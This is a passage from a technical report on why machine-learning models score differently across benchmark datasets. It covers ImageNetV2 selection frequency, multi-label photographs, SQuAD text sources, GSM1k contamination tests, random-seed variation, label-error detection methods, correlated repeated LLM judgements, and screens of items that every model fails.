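To check whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each of its photographs and a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in the earlier measurement, probably because the new workers were better paid and needed a good record. But ImageNetV2 went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The workers saw both sets mixed and did not know which photographs came from which, so the change in working conditions is unlikely to have reversed the order.

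The bias also shows up in the votes that Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues matched photographs on five votes each and used the remaining votes as a check, the average selection frequency of the chosen photographs fell from 71% to 69%. Matching on five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes causes part of the gap.

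Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. They measured accuracy at each level of selection frequency in ImageNetV2, then averaged the results, weighting each level by its share of the original set. With 40 votes per photograph, this cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Selection frequencies based on 40 votes are still noisy, so this estimate has some of the same bias. Correcting it with the *jackknife*, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5.

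By this last estimate, selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The result supports the view that the new photographs were harder, and explains how they became harder despite the matching. But workers leave a picture unticked both when the object is hard to recognise and when the label is wrong, and some of the ImageNet pictures that no worker ticked look mislabelled. Part of the 8 points may therefore come from label errors that the manual check missed.

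The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers tick more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction leaves out. Workers had also accepted the original photographs at two times, about a decade apart, while only the later workers had accepted the new ones. Overfitting may also contribute. The pattern across models is less informative here, because the slope of the line after the correction is 1.01 ± 0.09. An extra 5% of wrong labels would produce a gap of about this size and a slope of 0.95, which is within that margin.

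### Photographs with several correct labels

An ImageNet photograph is an ambiguous item if it shows objects from several classes, because ImageNet records only one label per photograph. For example, a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which each have their own class. If the label is "keyboard" and a model answers "mouse", the answer is counted as wrong.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, asked how much of the ImageNetV2 gap comes from photographs with more than one valid label. They took lists of all the valid labels for each photograph from two earlier relabelling projects. According to these lists, about 16% of the original photographs and 48% of the ImageNetV2 photographs have more than one valid label. They scored 315 models in three ways.

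| Scoring rule | Gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| The model's top answer must match the recorded label | 6 to 14 points |
| The model's top answer may match any valid label | 0 to 11 points |
| The model's top k answers should match all k valid labels | 0 to 6 points |

Under the last rule, variable top-k, the researchers take as many of the model's highest-ranked answers as the photograph has valid labels. If the desk photograph has three valid labels, they compare the model's top three answers with those labels. They average the results separately for photographs with one label, two labels and so on, then take the mean of those averages. The gap was below one point for 78 models when any valid label counted as correct, but for only four under variable top-k.

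These figures probably overstate how much of the gap the extra labels explain. The two lists of labels come from different projects, and the one for ImageNetV2 may accept more labels for similar photographs. That would raise scores on ImageNetV2 and narrow the gap even if the photographs themselves do not differ. When Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 photographs from each dataset in 2020, they found several valid labels for 30.0% of the original photographs and 34.4% of those in ImageNetV2, a difference of about 4 points instead of 32.

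The variable top-k gap is also hard to compare with a gap in ordinary accuracy. Because the rule weights each group equally, a few hundred photographs with five labels count as much as thousands with one, and the larger number of multi-label photographs in ImageNetV2 no longer affects the result. How the scores were calculated is also unclear. The published formula counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, including those that neither the model nor the label list names. A model that got all nine objects in a picture wrong would still score about 98%. The best published scores, on artificial collages of up to nine objects, are only about 70 to 75%, so they must come from a different calculation.

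Anzaku and colleagues conclude that, on average, models do as well or better on ImageNetV2, but their own figures do not support this. A more cautious reading is that extra valid labels explain some of the gap, and that how much they explain varies greatly between models.

Extra valid labels and selection frequency probably explain some of the same points. If a model's gap shrinks from 12 points to 1 when any valid label counts as correct, the extra labels seem to explain 11 points. Adding the 8 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency would bring the total to 19, which is more than the whole gap.

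Some photographs may well contribute to both figures. For example, if a keyboard is half hidden behind a large monitor, some workers will overlook it, which lowers the photograph's selection frequency, and a model is likely to answer "monitor". The overlap may be only partial, because the instructions told workers to tick the class regardless of what else was in the picture.

Anzaku and colleagues did not adjust for selection frequency, so we don't know how much its effect on the gap overlaps with the effect of counting any valid label as correct. Researchers could measure the overlap by relabeling both sets with the same procedure, adjusting ImageNetV2 for selection frequency, and then checking how much of the gap disappears when any valid label counts.

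### SQuAD with a different source of text

A rebuild can also change one step of the recipe on purpose. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this with SQuAD, a reading test in which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. They used the same instructions and interface as SQuAD, and the same pay adjusted for inflation. They collected one new test set from Wikipedia and one each from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each set has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions, and the passages have the same lengths as in SQuAD.

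The score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the label is "full baseball team", the answer "baseball team" gets an F1 score of 80%, because every word of the answer is right but one of the label's three words is missing. The table shows scores for people and for three of the more than 100 models, from strong to weak.

| Solver | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
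|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control. On average, models scored only 1.5 points lower on it than on SQuAD, so several years of competition had caused little overfitting, and the rebuilt procedure worked much like the original. The average drop was 3.8 points on the *New York Times* set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Since the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the source of the text must have caused most of the larger drops.

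The human scores suggest that the text lowered model scores by making the questions harder, rather than by leading workers to record worse answers. Three of the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD questions, then answered about 1,000 from each set. They lost 3.0 points on the Amazon set, only slightly more than the 2.7 they lost on the new Wikipedia set. If the Amazon set had many more wrong labels, their scores would have dropped further on it.

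Miller and colleagues also cleaned the Amazon set by hand, inspecting 1,839 questions on which the crowd workers had not all agreed. They dropped 46 of these questions and deleted faulty answers from 282. This changed the models' average score by less than 0.1 points. In a random sample of 192 questions per set, they judged 1.0% of the Amazon questions and 1.6% of the SQuAD questions ambiguous. Label quality therefore explains very little of the Amazon drop.

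It is less clear what makes the questions harder. The Reddit test set has a different mix of answer types, such as names and numbers, from SQuAD. Miller and colleagues estimated the effect of this difference by averaging each model's SQuAD scores across answer types, weighted by each type's share of the Reddit set. This predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. The same method predicted a drop of 1.9 points from differences in sentence structure, and almost none from differences in the kind of reasoning required.

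Part of the difficulty depends on a model's training data. Delphi, which was trained on six question-answering datasets including SQuAD, scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 87.7 on Amazon, a drop of 7 points compared with BERT-Large's 12. Training data may also explain why Sugawara and colleagues found no significant effect of passage source, although their questions were multiple-choice and their models were different. The Amazon questions are much harder than SQuAD's for models trained only on SQuAD, but hardly any harder for people.

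### GSM1k as a test for contamination

New items are especially useful for detecting contamination, because no model can have trained on them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They banned the use of language models and kept the set private. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that has memorised GSM8K should score lower on GSM1k.

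Zhang and colleagues matched difficulty by the number of steps in the solution. GSM8K's written solutions mark each calculation with a tag, so a program can count the steps. To get a four-step problem, the team showed a writer three four-step examples from GSM8K and asked for a new one. They requested each step count in the same proportion as in GSM8K. Models also make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's as well.

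Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, and they ran three checks. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people who solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, this check could easily miss a difference of a tenth in either direction. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, so its scores could hardly have differed.

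Some models scored much lower on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8.0 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%.

These results are better evidence of equal difficulty than the checks on people, because harder problems or worse labels should have lowered the leading models' scores too. A small rise in difficulty that hurts weaker models more does not explain the pattern either. Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B scored almost the same on GSM8K (56.6% and 55.2%), but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on GSM1k and Llama-2-70B lost 0.8.

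So some models had an advantage on the old problems. To see whether they had memorised them, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation.) The relationship is weak and has clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a model trained for mathematics, lost 7.2 points although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8K problems, lost almost nothing.

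A drop on GSM1k therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on the GSM8K test items. The model's developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or released whichever version from the training run scored best on GSM8K. A strong model may also have seen the test problems and still show no drop, because it can solve new ones just as well.

The drops also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues first showed each model five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, then repeated the test with examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, so the grading program had probably rejected many correct answers in the first format. Zhang and colleagues read some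 models' badly formatted answers by hand and found no major change in their results. The broad pattern held under both prompts, but a drop of a few points for a single model is weak evidence, since changing the prompt can shift the gap by that much.

### Faults that the recipe reproduces

A faithful rebuild repeats the faults of the original procedure. Suppose the procedure produces 10% wrong labels, and a model gets 90% of the correctly labelled items right and matches 5% of the wrong labels. It scores 81.5% on the old set and, apart from chance variation, 81.5% on the new one. The matching scores are evidence against overfitting and contamination, but the model could get the same scores if every label were right and the items were harder.

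The same limit applies to a gap between two different datasets. Suppose models score 90% on dataset X and 75% on dataset Y, and researchers rebuild Y by its own recipe. A score near 75% on the new version would mean that the low score comes from the recipe rather than from Y's particular items. It would not show whether the recipe produces hard questions, wrong labels or both.

Changing one step can show whether that step matters, as it did for the source of the text in SQuAD, but a single step often affects both difficulty and label quality. For GSM1k, a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This stage left 1,419 of 2,108 problems. A rebuild without the second solver would probably have more wrong labels. It would also keep more of the correctly labelled problems that are hard enough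 for a careful person to get wrong, so a lower score could come from wrong labels or from harder problems.

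## Repeated runs, random seeds and training records

Running the same model recipe on a dataset again with a different seed is a much easier experiment than rebuilding the dataset. In training, the seed fixes the model's starting values and the order of the training items, and in sampling it fixes the choice of each word. The items, labels and grading program stay the same, so any change in the score comes from those random choices.

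### What changing the seed tests

To compare two datasets, researchers can run the model on both several times with different random seeds and calculate the gap for each run. If the gaps in five runs are 15, 14, 16, 15 and 15 points, the choice of seed does not explain them. If they are 4, −3, 6, −1 and 2 points, the average gap is 1.6 points, but the gaps vary by more than that from run to run, so the choice of seed is enough to explain the average gap.

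How much the score varies depends largely on the number of items. Let pᵢ be the chance that a fresh run gets item i right. If the items vary independently of each other, the standard deviation of the score on n items is

√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n.

If p(1 − p) averages 0.05, the standard deviation is 2.2 points for 100 items and 0.2 points for 10,000. A gap of 3 points between two sets of 100 items could therefore easily disappear with another seed.

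Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured this variation on MultiNLI in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained five sizes of BERT, from Mini to Large, on general text with ten seeds per size, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the task with five seeds, which gave 50 models per size. On about 10,000 MultiNLI items, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, but individual answers were much less stable. Two BERT-Base models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8% of items, yet their accuracies differed by 0.1 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

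A gap of several points between two large datasets will therefore usually remain when the seed changes. A gap that remains across seeds isn't due to luck with the seed, but it could still be due to luck in the choice of items, because every run uses the same ones. The effects of hard questions, wrong labels and contamination also persist from run to run.

### Items solved in some runs and in none

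Repeated runs are more informative about single items. If a model solves an item in 5 of 10 runs, it is normally capable of solving that item. If it solves an item in 0 of 10, the item may be too hard for it, or the label may be wrong and the model right every time. The model may also have been unlucky, since a model with a 10% chance of success per run fails all ten runs 35% of the time.

More runs reduce the role of luck but cannot separate hard items from mislabelled ones. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 items are too hard for the model and another 40 have wrong labels that its answers never match. After ten runs, the model has scored 0 out of 10 on all 100, and also on some items that it sometimes gets right. After a thousand runs, it has matched the label at least once on most of those other items but never on the 100, and the scores don't show which 40 are mislabelled. Ten identical answers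 that contradict the label are more suspicious than ten different ones, but they are weak evidence of a wrong label because a model can also make the same mistake every time.

Repeated runs do limit how many labels can be wrong. If a model gets an item right with probability p, its error rate on that item is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that two independent runs both fail, and the second is the chance that one fails and the next succeeds. An item that no run solves adds 1 to the first term and nothing to the second, while an item that half the runs solve adds a quarter to each. The first term, averaged over a dataset, measures persistent error. Zhong and colleagues estimated that BERT-Large's 16.1% error rate on MultiNLI consisted of 11.1 points of persistent error and 5.0 points of variation between runs. Wrong labels that BERT-Large never matches can therefore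 make up at most 11.1% of the items. Wrong labels that it sometimes matches count only partly towards this limit.

### Items on which larger models did worse

If a large model fails an item that a small one solves, the label may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues first had to show that such items exist, and comparing one model of each size proves little. One BERT-Large model did worse than one BERT-Base model on 4.5% of items, but two BERT-Base models disagreed on 8%.

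They instead calculated, for each item, the share of runs of each size that got it right, and subtracted the small model's share from the large model's. To find out how many large drops chance alone would produce, they also split the runs into two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, and compared those. If D(t) is the share of items with a drop of at least t in the real comparison and D₀(t) is the share in the mixed one, then on average

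share of items on which the larger model is truly worse ≥ D(t) − D₀(t).

For BERT-Mini and BERT-Large on MultiNLI, with t set to 40 points, D was 4.2% and D₀ was 0.3%. BERT-Large was therefore worse on at least 4% of the items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. The lower bound ranged from 1% to 4% across MultiNLI, SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same).

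Zhong and colleagues then checked the labels of items that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong. For each task, one of the researchers judged 100 items, about half from this group and half from the rest of the dataset, without knowing which group an item came from.

| Task | Items | Label correct | Debatable | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Large model worse | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
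| MultiNLI | All others | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| SST-2 | Large model worse | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2 | All others | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| QQP | Large model worse | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP | All others | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Wrong and debatable labels were more common in the groups of items where BERT-Large did worse, and a second researcher who repeated the check found the same pattern. The percentages are rough, because 10% of such a group is about five items. But more than half of the labels in each of these groups were correct, and the researchers found no pattern that explained why BERT-Large failed on the correctly labeled items. Consistent failure by the stronger model is therefore a reason to check a label, but not enough reason to reject it.

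### Dataset cartography

Around 2020, when researchers usually trained a separate classifier for each dataset, two methods for finding wrong labels became well known. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the record of a single training run. During training, a model passes through the training set several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, the researchers noted the probability q that the model gave to each item's label. Over E epochs, the item's *confidence* is the mean of these probabilities,

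μ = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_E)/E,

and its *variability* is their standard deviation,

σ = √{[(q₁ − μ)² + (q₂ − μ)² + … + (q_E − μ)²]/E}.

Plotting every item by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset with three main regions. The table shows an invented item from each region.

| Probability of the label after each of five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
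| 0.10, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | "Ambiguous" |
| 0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |

"Ambiguous" here means only that the model's predictions vary, and the item may still have a single correct answer. Mislabelled items tend to fall in the hard-to-learn region. In one example from WinoGrande, a dataset in which the model chooses which of two words fits a gap, Amy's handwriting is neat and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them was careless. The correct answer is Cynthia, but the item is labelled "Amy".

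To detect mislabeled items with the map, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items, all from the easy region, and retrained the model. The flipped items moved to the map's low-confidence region. The researchers used them to fit a simple rule that flags an item if its confidence is too low, then applied the rule to the original datasets. It flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items, but 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI items.

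Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged items and 13% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 76% and 4% in SNLI. The 67% is especially uncertain because the paper describes a sample of 50 flagged items per dataset, which cannot be right for WinoGrande if the rule flagged only 31.

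Flagged items were much more likely to be faulty than unflagged ones, but a quarter to a third of the flagged items were sound but hard for the model. The rule also missed most of the faults. If 13% of WinoGrande's unflagged items are faulty, that is about 5,000 items, compared with about 20 among the flagged ones. Counting flagged items would therefore give a very poor estimate of WinoGrande's label quality.

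### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues used the second method, confident learning, to select the suspicious items that crowd workers reviewed in their audit of ten test sets. The method uses a trained model's predictions rather than its behavior during training, and it has five steps.

1. For each item, obtain the probability of every class from a model that has not trained on that item. For most of the ten datasets, the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of the test set and predicted the remaining part, until every item had a prediction.
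2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the items that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Assign an item to a class if its probability for that class exceeds the threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Count how often each label goes with each assigned class, and scale the counts to match the number of items with each label. The share of items whose assigned class differs from the label is an estimate of e, the share of wrong labels.
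5. Flag that share of the items, choosing those whose label has the lowest probability relative to the most probable other class.

The thresholds allow for classes that the model generally predicts with less confidence. Suppose the model gives an average probability of 0.9 to "cat" on pictures labelled "cat", but only 0.7 to "dog" on pictures labelled "dog". If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.75 on a picture labelled "cat", the method counts that picture as a probable dog. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the item's true class, but annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred cat than a clear one.

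Reviewers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items as errors across the ten datasets, and Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of all labels are wrong. The confirmation rate ranged from about 90% in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips, to 15% in MNIST, where 85 of the 100 flagged digits had the right label. When a dataset has few wrong labels, most flagged items are likely to be unusual or unclear examples. For instance, one wrongly flagged photograph shows an aeroplane from inside the cockpit.

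The method also missed many faulty labels. Experts reviewed up to one flagged and one unflagged photograph from each ImageNet class, and found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because the method had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. But for more than half of the unflagged photographs with label problems, both the recorded label and another label were correct. These photographs are ambiguous rather than mislabeled, so the share of labels that are simply wrong is much lower than 20%.

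Correcting the errors barely affected the overall rankings, but it could matter more on a noisier dataset. To test this, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which increased the share of originally mislabelled ones, and scored the models against the corrected labels. When this share rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a 5-point increase was enough for VGG-11 to overtake the larger VGG-19. This test assumes that a noisier dataset would have the same kinds of errors as those confident learning found in these two datasets.

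### How the two methods have held up

Researchers still use both ideas, though later versions have changed the details. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors on images and tabular data, with both artificial and real label errors. To compare them fairly, the study had each detector flag as many items as there were wrong labels and measured the share of errors it missed. No detector was best everywhere. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs, as dataset cartography does, but then compared the given label's probability with that of the most probable alternative. Confident learning traditionally uses predictions from models that were not trained on the item, but using such predictions did not consistently help the other methods.

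Explaining a score gap requires distinguishing wrong labels from hard items, and neither method does this reliably. Both measure how well a label fits the patterns a model has learned. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out that rare but correctly labelled items also fit those patterns badly. If a dataset contains only a few pictures of an unusual dog breed, either method may flag them as mislabelled. George and colleagues also warn that tests with randomly flipped labels can make detectors look more effective than they are, because real labelling mistakes concentrate in particular kinds of item and are harder to find.

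An experiment in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) shows that difficult images can be mistaken for mislabelled ones. Confident learning, applied to held-out CIFAR-10 images, gave estimates between 5.2 points below and 0.4 points above the true rate of wrong labels in the training set. When grainy visual noise was added to the held-out images, it overestimated the rate by up to 10 points, although the training labels had not changed. With another type of visual noise, the estimates ranged from 4 points too low to 3 points too high. If the photographs in dataset Y are grainier than those in dataset X, confident learning may therefore report more label errors in Y even if the labels are equally good. Correcting for this requires checking samples of both flagged and unflagged items from each dataset.

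### Sampling several answers from a language model

Most people who test a large language model cannot retrain it, so they sample several answers to each question instead. Two scores summarise the results. *mean@k* is the average share of k answers that are correct, and *pass@k* is the share of items for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model has a chance p of answering an item correctly, the expected values for that item are

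mean@k = p and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Comparing mean@10 with pass@10 shows how much of the error persists across runs. For example, a model could have a mean@10 of 50% on two datasets. In one, it has a 50% chance of solving each item on every run, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. In the other, it always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is 50%. Only the second dataset has a large group of unsolved items that could be mislabelled. The comparison works badly for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

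In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated how often unsolved items are faulty. They used SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training models. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted each task eight times. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then looked for tests that reject correct solutions, without knowing how often Qwen had passed. A suspected fault counted only if a coding agent wrote a reasonable alternative solution and ran the tests to show that they rejected it.

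In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that Qwen never solved had such a grader error, compared with 20% of those it solved one to seven times. Human annotators had labeled the tasks for another project, and their labels showed a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. Repairing tasks also supported the verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a task's description, Qwen passed an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. One task went from zero passes to seven after they added a single sentence.

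The 20% shows that a partly solved item can also be faulty. One task asks for a warning message without giving its wording, and the tests accept only the original programmer's exact sentence, so a model passes only when it happens to choose the same words. The tests can also be too lenient. Even on the tasks kept after the audit, at least 26% of the distinct solutions that passed were wrong. A record of 5 out of 10 therefore shows that the grader sometimes accepts the model's answers, but not that the item is sound.

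The 74% applies to one small model and one collection of tasks. A stronger model would probably solve more of the sound tasks but few of the broken ones, so a larger share of its unsolved tasks would be faulty. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Qwen further. On tasks it had never solved before, it passed 7.6% of attempts if the audit had cleared the task and 0.8% if the audit had found a grader error. An improved solver can therefore partly separate hard tasks from faulty ones, which more runs of the original solver cannot do.

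OpenAI used repeated runs to choose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit. Its model o3 attempted the tasks 64 times, and at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, so the other two-fifths or so may simply have been hard. OpenAI did not report the same check for tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the audit does not show how much more common faults are among the 138.

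A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests contamination. A task can therefore be faulty even if a model solves it every time.

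### Why ten answers are not ten witnesses

If a model gives the same answer ten times and the label disagrees, the ten answers may not be independent evidence against the label. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how independent such repeated judgements are. Seven open models judged whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgements.

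The researchers describe the results with a *beta-binomial* model. Each item has its own chance of getting a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, and the repeated verdicts on that item are like flips of a coin with that chance. Let m be the average chance and ρ the correlation between two verdicts on the same item. The share of positive verdicts among N then has the variance

[m(1 − m)/N] · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

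With independent verdicts, ρ is zero and the second bracket is 1. Otherwise, N verdicts carry as much information as

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong answers, so that the difference between the two did not inflate it. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated judge under the standard prompt, ten more verdicts would raise the figure from 1.81 to 1.89.

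Correlation makes unanimous mistakes far more common. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time on average. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept the same wrong answer ten times out of ten about once in ten billion cases. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.7, it does so in nearly 4% of cases.

Because verdicts are correlated, majority voting helps much less than it would if they were independent. In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez, a single verdict was right about 86% of the time. The majority of ten was right 99.6% of the time when verdicts were independent, 88.5% when their correlation (ρ) was 0.5, and no more often than a single verdict when ρ was 0.9. Ignoring the correlation also makes judges look more reliable than they are. A standard statistical model that assumes independent verdicts underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations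 of model, prompt and dataset.

These figures are for models that judge answers, and models that solve problems may behave differently. But a rough calculation from the BERT results gives a similar result. BERT-Large's accuracy on MultiNLI was 83.9%, so the total variance of a single result is 0.839 × 0.161 = 0.135. Variation between runs on the same item accounts for 0.050 of this, which leaves a correlation of about 0.63 between runs. By the same formula, even 50 freshly trained models provide only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

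Ten samples from one model on one item can give a useful estimate of how often the model will match the label. They add little evidence about whether the label is right, because whatever misleads the model once is likely to mislead it again. Other models may avoid that mistake, although different models often share failures.

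## Questions that every model gets wrong

A model that fails an item ten times may be repeating its own mistake. That explanation is less likely when dozens of different models fail the item, but the item could still be either very hard or mislabelled.

Benchmark makers have often assumed that questions every model gets wrong are hard. When models score close to 100% on a dataset, a common way to build a harder one is to keep only the questions that chosen models get wrong. Guo measured how many questions with wrong labels this method keeps.

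### Why strict screens collect wrong labels

Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs because people have relabelled all of them twice. Annotators for ReImageNet (2026) drew a box around every noticeable object and named its class. Raters for ReaL (2020) accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet and counted an ImageNet label as wrong if the annotators had found no object of that class in the photograph. The share of wrong labels is 11.1% by this rule and 15.7% by the equivalent rule for ReaL. The two projects agree on whether the ImageNet label is right for 86% of the photographs.

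Guo ran 103 public classifiers, including a main group of 66 trained on ImageNet's own labels. All 66 failed on the same 1,892 photographs, or 3.8% of the total, and 61% of those photographs have a wrong label.

A short derivation explains the increase from 11.1% to 61%. Suppose a dataset has N items and a share π of its labels are wrong. A screen lets through a share f of all items and a share c of the mislabelled ones. There are then fN survivors, of which πcN are mislabelled, so the share of survivors with a wrong label is

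θ = πcN/(fN) = πc/f.

This share is higher than π whenever mislabelled items survive more often than items in general. For the screen of 66 models,

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038/0.111 ≈ 0.21,

so about 21% of the mislabelled photographs survived. The correctly labelled survivors are 39% of 3.8%, or 1.5% of all photographs. Since 88.9% of all photographs have a correct label, under 2% of the correctly labelled ones survived.

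The same calculation works for milder screens. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Screen | All photographs that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Mislabelled photographs that survive | Correctly labelled photographs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 models fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

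From the first row to the last, the number of correctly labelled photographs remaining falls by a factor of 11, and the number of mislabelled ones by a factor of less than 3. Each added model removes the correctly labelled photographs it recognises, but to remove a mislabelled one it has to give the same wrong class as the label, out of 1,000 classes. Even so, at least one of the 66 models matched the wrong label on 79% of the mislabelled photographs, perhaps because they had all trained on ImageNet's labels.

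Only 11% of the images that all 66 models got wrong are correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark wants. Another 61% have a wrong label, and 26% have a correct label but are ambiguous because they show several labelled objects. For 71% of the images that every model got wrong, at least one model had named something that the ReImageNet annotators also found in the picture.

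Guo also ranked the photographs by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the label, which is a simple way to detect label errors, and took as many of the lowest-ranked photographs as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and the screen had also kept 77%. A screen meant to find hard photographs therefore selects mostly the same ones as a method for finding mislabelled ones.

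### Predicting the share of wrong labels

Guo fitted a curve to hundreds of screens built from the 66 models. For screens that require more models to fail, it is approximately

θ = 1.48 · π · f^(−0.42),

so each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.34. When the screen instead gives one model more attempts at each photograph, the factor is 1.49.

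The curve fits new models on the same photographs well. Its average error was 2.4 points both for screens built from 22 models that learned from images paired with text and for screens built from 14 models with much larger training sets. Guo then applied the rules of published benchmarks to the ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-D's rule keeps pictures that four models failed. The curve predicted 41.5% wrong labels for that rule, and the measured figure was 41.4%. ImageNet-Hard's rule keeps pictures that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. The curve predicted 47.3% for that rule, and the measured figure was 53.6%.

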